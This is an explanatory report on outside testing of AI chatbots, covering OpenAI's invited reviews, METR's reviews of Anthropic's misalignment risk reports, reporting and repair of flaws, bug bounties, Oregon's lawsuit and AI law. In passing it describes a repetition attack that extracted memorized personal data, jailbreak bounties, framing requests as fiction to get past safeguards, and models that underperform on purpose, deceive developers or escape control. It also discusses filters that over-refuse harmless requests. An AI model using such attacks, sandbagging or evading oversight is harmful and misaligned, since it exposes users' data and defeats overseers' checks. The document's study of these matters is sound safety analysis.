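Developers have a strong reason not to publish the conversations. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing a name may not hide someone's identity if they describe their school, illness and family. But a figure can be checked without publishing the records behind it. For example, independent clinicians could score a random sample on the developer's own computers and publish only the totals and error rates. The court order for 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations in the *Times* lawsuit suggests that a developer can supply records to outsiders under restrictions, though that order was for a legal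 case, not a public study.

Without such a check, usage records deserve moderate trust. The developer has the best data on frequency, but it also controls the definitions, the scoring and what is published. An embarrassing figure, such as an estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with its chatbot, is easier to believe than a flattering one because the company had less reason to exaggerate it.

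### Invited review at OpenAI

Some outside reviewers get deeper access by agreement with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that outsiders are invited to do, mostly on severe risks such as chatbots helping people with biological weapons or hacking.

In independent evaluations, outside teams test a model with their own methods, often before its release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some of these teams early versions of the model and results it had selected from its own tests. Teams working on hacking and biological risks tested the model with and without its safeguards. Several organizations could also read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which helped them look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

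A methodology review examines how OpenAI tested a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected others. Readers can see how the review affected the test, even without access to the dangerous version.

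The third kind relies on specialists. OpenAI gave a panel of them a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, and asked them to work through biological scenarios of their own. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Their scores are informed opinions about uplift and don't replace an experiment with novices.

All three can produce better evidence about a model's dangerous abilities than a public account would, but they provide little evidence about how the finished app treats ordinary users, especially if the reviewers tested an early version that OpenAI later changed.

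### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

A review of documents can reach a clear conclusion and still leave readers with little to check. In its periodic Risk Reports, Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. One section of the August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from less severe or less pervasive misalignment. It rated the risk low, up from very low in February.

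Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk had been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

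These judgments are consistent, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe poses little risk of one, even if nobody knows what goals it has. But this reassurance is temporary, since developers keep making their models more capable. If METR is right, Anthropic would need better evidence about misalignment to give a much more capable model the same rating.

METR read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. The examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who have read only the public version can't judge whether METR interpreted the examples correctly. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but if METR is right, the public version still gave readers too much confidence in the monitoring.

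The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal report and ran no new tests of a chatbot. Their review supports a conclusion about how well Anthropic had argued its case, but not about how often Claude gives users harmful answers or whether it is safe for teenagers.

METR's access varied across its other reviews of Anthropic. For a March 2026 review of risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR published its view that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research, as well as an updated review that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

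Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive internal data for a later review of the same subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### What contracts allow reviewers to publish

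Invited reviewers usually have to accept conditions. OpenAI requires a non-disclosure agreement, and it reviews and approves publications to check for confidential information and factual errors. One published extract from its contracts requires a reviewer to get written approval before publishing research, and treats a non-public model's outputs as confidential. Another lets researchers publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from a publicly available version. OpenAI's control over publication can therefore depend on whether a version was tested before or after its release.

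Companies have good reason to check the facts in a review, since a reviewer may misunderstand an internal system. But a company with the power to approve reviews could also use it to block critical ones. Suppose five of ten outside reviews are favorable and five are critical, and the company blocks four of the critical ones. Readers would see six reviews, five of them favorable, and every published word could be accurate. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has done this, but readers could not detect it if it had.

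Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Readers know this only because METR was able to tell them.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's and publish the results of their risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could no longer veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

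In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

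That right to disclose lets readers distinguish a conclusion they can check from one they must take on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Greater access can thus give the public a better-informed judgment while letting them see less of the evidence for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that keeping evidence private is a poor way to develop safety standards. Researchers have not agreed on how to test whether advanced models might try to escape human control, and if the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find mistakes in it or work out better methods. The argument is weaker where good standards already exist. For example, a trusted reviewer can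 check whether a filter was switched on without publishing much, because this is simpler than determining whether a model has dangerous goals.

### Money, ties and the next invitation

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with credits for its models, and some decline the payment. It says payment never depends on the results. That removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, but a reviewer may still worry about getting the next contract.

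Unpaid reviewers can also worry about access, since a group that has built its work on early versions of models would lose a great deal if a developer stopped inviting it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because it is too small and because the company can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also points to personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

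METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's argument in May and criticized its evidence in October, so its ties to the company have not prevented serious criticism. But METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation when it published both reviews, and nobody can tell how they would have read otherwise. Anthropic says evaluators need independence and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Fixed terms of access would also help, because they would stop a developer from ending a review after seeing an unwelcome draft. The Youth AI Safety Institute's funding raises similar questions, although the Institute tested the public product and didn't need an invitation.

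### Testing without permission

Uninvited testers can publish without a developer's approval, but the developer's terms of service may forbid the test. OpenAI argued in court that Adam Raine had violated its terms by getting around its protections. A researcher who tells ChatGPT that a dangerous request is for a novel is doing much the same thing. A researcher who registers as a 13-year-old also violates the terms if they require users to give their true age.

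Such terms can affect research even if the developer never sues, because it can close a researcher's account, which may end a study halfway through. The Irish account in *Safety Not Found* was suspended for a time. A suspension may also be the correct response, since a developer that never suspended anyone for suspicious messages would have weak protections.

The risk to researchers is the main argument for the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A developer would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. The rules could require testers to use invented personal details, leave other users' data alone, stop once they had shown the problem, and report serious weaknesses before publishing them. A separate promise to restore suspended accounts would matter as much to many researchers. Without such protection, the people most willing to test may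 be those with large legal budgets or little to lose, and developers may choose most of the critics who test their systems.

Developers have reasonable objections to an unlimited right to test:

- **Misuse.** An attacker could claim to be a researcher after being caught, and a published method of getting past a safeguard can help people who want to use it.
- **Privacy.** A tester who finds a way to extract other people's conversations may expose them in the course of proving it.
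- **Security.** Outsiders who hold sensitive access become targets themselves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes that they reached no sensitive information.
- **Illegal material.** A company can promise not to sue, but it can't exempt anyone from criminal law. The Canadian online-harms audit left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons, although that is among the most serious harms a chatbot could produce.

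These objections are better reasons to set conditions on testing than to ban it generally. The first two are reasons for rules about how to test and what to publish, while the third mainly concerns access that ordinary users don't have. Legislators may need to authorize a few closely supervised testers to deal with the fourth, since no contract between a researcher and a company can solve it.

Developers also test each other's products. According to news reports in June 2026, Meta used contractors who posed as minors to test rival companies' chatbots. As an outside tester, Meta had a commercial interest in finding failures, but complete transcripts could still show what a rival's chatbot can say to an apparent child. If Meta claimed that its own chatbot was safer, readers would want to know whether it had first used the same prompts to fix its own product.

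The practice also weakens one of Meta's earlier arguments. The company had dismissed *The Wall Street Journal*'s tests, some of them on accounts registered to minors, as manufactured. A company that has people pose as minors to test its competitors can still dispute how journalists choose and interpret such conversations, but it can't easily call the method itself worthless. Anyone drafting a safe harbor would have to decide whether it covers competitors too. Including them could produce more evidence about every chatbot, though a developer might fear that a rival would use the tests to collect answers for training its own model.

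## What happens after a failure is reported

A test protects users only if someone acts on the result. After a tester reports a failure, the developer has to reproduce it, decide whether it matters, fix the cause, retest the chatbot and tell people what changed. A finding can stall at any of these stages, and outsiders can rarely see where.

### A test of OpenAI's reporting form

In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) got harmful answers from GPT-5 through an account they had created for Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin. They used software that made the account appear to be in Ireland. CCDH then tested what happens when a child in the European Union reports such answers. OpenAI's help article on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sends users to a web form for reporting content.

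On September 16, CCDH held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. The next day it chose the 20 most harmful answers and reported each one separately, selecting the matching category on the form. It then monitored Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI sent one reply, on September 24, without identifying the report it was answering. According to CCDH, the reply didn't address the harmful answers or offer Mimi any next step. CCDH's account doesn't include a comment from OpenAI.

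The headline result is that 19 of 20 reports got no response, but OpenAI may still have read those 19 or fixed a problem without telling Mimi. All 20 reports also came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single complaint and answered it once. To estimate how often the form gets a response, testers would need to send single reports from many accounts over several weeks. They would also need to resend the original prompts to find out whether anything changed.

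Even so, a real 13-year-old in Mimi's position would not have known whether anyone had read the other reports. It is less clear whether the law entitled her to an answer, because EU lawmakers wrote the act's rules on such reports mainly for services that store users' content, while a chatbot generates its own.

Researchers also struggle to report flaws. In an April 2025 talk about the proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre said that people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to either tell nobody because they don't know where to report it, email a single company, or post it on social media before someone else does. Longpre et al. want a standard form that collects the details a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. They also want a way to pass each report to every company affected, since an attack that works on one company's model may work on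 others.

### Why developers reject or delay valid reports

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a developer who tries a reported prompt a few times and gets only refusals may wrongly close the case. The developer can often avoid this by finding the original conversation in its logs, if the tester says which account they used and when.

A developer may also reproduce an answer and decide that it isn't a failure, as OpenAI did when testers found a way out of Study Mode. Or it may agree that the answer was bad but make fixing it a low priority, because the harm is minor or a fix would cause worse problems. These decisions can be reasonable, but a tester who hears nothing can't tell whether the developer considered the report and rejected it or never saw it. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of the outside recommendations on gpt-oss, and developers could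 do the same for serious reports about their chatbots.

### Repairs that are too narrow

The quickest repair is to block the exact prompt in the report, but a slightly different prompt may still work. In July 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a simple repetitive instruction could make ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorized in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They warned that a developer could easily block the instruction without fixing the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorized the text.

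OpenAI restricted such instructions, but in January 2024 Dropbox's security researchers reported that the restriction covered only the simplest kind of repetition and that longer repeated phrases still worked. According to Dropbox, OpenAI then extended its filter to cover those phrases. The outside tests prompted this broader repair and confirmed that the filter had changed, but they didn't show that the text had been removed from the model.

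Testers can detect a narrow repair by giving the developer only some of their prompts. Suppose a chatbot fails on 80 of 200 prompts. The testers randomly split the prompts in half, send one half to the developer and keep the other secret. After the repair, they run both halves again. The table shows what they might find.

| | Failures on the 100 prompts the developer saw | Failures on the 100 prompts kept secret |
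|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 40 | 40 |
| After a narrow repair | 2 | 37 |
| After a general repair | 8 | 9 |

The secret prompts show that the narrow repair barely helped, but someone who retested only the prompts that the developer had seen would think it was the better one. Testers have to run the secret prompts without revealing them to the developer, which is difficult because the developer can read conversations on its own service. They may need to write new variants for every retest.

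Testers also need to repeat the prompt enough times when they retest. If a prompt used to succeed 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 safe answers in a row to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate has fallen. Even then, the improvement may have come from a new model rather than a repair. Users benefit either way, but without a repair the failure could return with the next model.

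### Repairs that block harmless requests

A developer can also fix a failure too broadly. Suppose a new filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and only 1% of harmless ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the filter will block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones out of every million. Some of the people it turns away may need help, such as a teenager who asks how to support a friend who self-harms.

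Anthropic developed filters, which it calls constitutional classifiers, to check what users ask and what the model answers. It invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours of work, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a revised version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. That would be about 3,800 more refusals a day for a service with a million daily requests.

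A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a retest that contains only harmful requests, so a retest should also include harmless requests that resemble them. The XSTest prompts serve this purpose, though a developer could tune a chatbot to pass a fixed public list, just as it can tune one to block a published attack.

### Bug bounties and press reports

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find flaws and report them privately. Longpre said Google had paid $12 million in a year for flaws found in its software. In April 2025, researchers had no comparable payments for most other AI flaws, such as harmful advice, although OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to introduce some. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress establish bounties for AI safety because companies test their models before release but not adequately afterwards.

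A bounty gives the developer a chance to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, and rewards testers for documenting it properly. But the company usually decides which flaws qualify and what the tester may publish. Anthropic's bounty paid for finding a universal jailbreak, and Snap's paid for generating images from a list. A parent who reported that a promised alert never arrived might not qualify for either bounty.

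Journalists can report failures that a company would rather not discuss, and publicity pressures the company to respond. After Reuters asked about passages in Meta's written chatbot policy that allowed romantic conversations with children, Meta quickly removed them, but this didn't prove that the chatbots now behaved differently. Press reports can also lead to hurried fixes. If an article prints the prompts, the developer can block those exact words and truthfully say that they no longer work, while readers try variations.

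Companies seldom publish how many reports they receive, reject or act on, so outsiders can't compare how well private reporting and publication work. A tester can combine the two by reporting a flaw privately and setting a date for publication, as Nasr and colleagues did. The deadline gives the developer time to fix the flaw properly and a reason not to ignore the report. A shorter deadline makes sense when users are already being hurt and can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, for instance by not relying on parental alerts.

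Developers also need to disclose what they repaired. OpenAI added a warning to its help page about the delay before parental alerts become active. The warning is useful to parents whether or not the Youth AI Safety Institute's report prompted it, but it doesn't show that the alerts work after the delay.

### Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI

Authorities can use an outside test while its results are still disputed. On November 17, 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, alleging that the company broke consumer protection law by misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The state alleges that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are easy to bypass, that parents got no alert when a young user asked about subjects such as suicide or eating disorders, and that OpenAI often fails to confirm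 that a parent has consented to a child's account.

Oregon cites outside research in its public case against OpenAI. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) says "multiple studies" have shown that ChatGPT exposes children to harmful messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. CCDH says its 2025 study *Fake Friend* is helping Oregon's case, according to Newsroom America. Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, which makes evidence from elsewhere, including tests, more important.

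A misrepresentation claim is about the difference between what a company promised and what it delivered, so Oregon may not need to know how often ChatGPT harms real children. The exact wording of the promise matters. If a company says that a safeguard always works, one genuine failure disproves it. OpenAI says that it alerts parents in "limited" situations, so a missing alert counts against it only if the promise covered that conversation. *Fake Friend*'s 53% figure came from the API. The study's conversations in the app would be stronger evidence for Oregon, because the app is what OpenAI offered to families.

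Oregon's allegation about missing alerts resembles the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding. If the state relies on the Institute's conversations, the dispute over activation times will matter in court too. But a court can order OpenAI to produce its alert logs, as one ordered it to produce conversations in the *Times* case, so the lawsuit could settle that dispute.

A state can also use an outside test as evidence of what a company knew. Oregon calls OpenAI's violations "willful". When Florida sued the company, the state Attorney General's Office said that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ignored "internal and external safety warnings". If a tester sent OpenAI a report in August, the company would find it hard to claim in November that it hadn't been told of the alleged problem. The report could still be wrong. If the company investigated and found that the test was flawed,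 careful records would help it show that it had done so.

OpenAI had not responded to Oregon's suit when OPB published its story. Eight other states had sued in October. After lawsuits by multiple states, a spokesperson said OpenAI would keep working with experts and building safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders. That statement doesn't address Oregon's allegation that the alerts failed. No court has ruled yet on Oregon's allegations.

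### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws in the EU and California requires a developer to have outsiders test its finished consumer chatbot and publish the results. The strongest testing duties apply to the most powerful models and to catastrophic risks. California's companion chatbot law covers products but doesn't require a safety test. The table includes three federal proposals that were not law in early December 2026.

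| Law or proposal | Must testing be independent? | Product or model? | Must developers publish results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful models | No | Model | No general duty |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Usually, with exceptions | Mainly the model | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |
| California SB 53 (frontier AI) | No, but large developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators | Model | Summaries of risk assessments |
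| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | No testing duty | Product | The safety protocol, but no test results |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, by government evaluators | Model | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Yes, by independent organizations | Model | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Yes, by independent organizations | Model | Unclear |

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to test them adversarially, document the tests, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Developers may do the testing themselves. These duties have applied since August 2025, with a longer transition for older models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

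The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to use independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluations concern risks such as help with biological weapons and can take into account how people will use the model. A signatory could follow these rules without having anyone check whether a parental alert reaches a parent.

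#### California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025).

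Most failures that a red team finds in a chatbot would not count as incidents under California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that this law and New York's similar RAISE Act generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A dangerous answer to a tester posing as a teenager fits neither category, so the law would not require the company to report it, even if it gave warning of a reportable disaster.

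SB 243 is more relevant to the disputes over ChatGPT for Teens. As enacted in October 2025, it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, though whether that includes general assistants such as ChatGPT is debatable. Operators must have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take breaks. From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like OpenAI's figures on hotlines, that count will leave out conversations that warranted a referral but didn't get one.

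#### The federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares the three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would also have to report incidents and could face civil penalties (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, based on checks by independent organizations.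 The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organizations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

These proposals would make testing more independent, but they focus on models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A test of such a model could miss a failure in an app's age prediction or alerts. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise more transparency from developers, but neither their announcement nor *Transformer*'s comparison indicates whether the public would see the test results.

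Some developers may face an outside audit sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Common Sense Media, the parent of the Youth AI Safety Institute, had joined other groups in asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The letter concerned advanced models and treated further protections for children who use chatbots as a separate matter.

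Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill called the SAFE KIDS Act. *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, published by Curtis's office, describes a federal framework covering harmful content, emotional dependence and the use of children's personal information. To find a broken parental alert under such rules, someone would have to test the app itself on accounts where the alert was active, and test it again after each major update.
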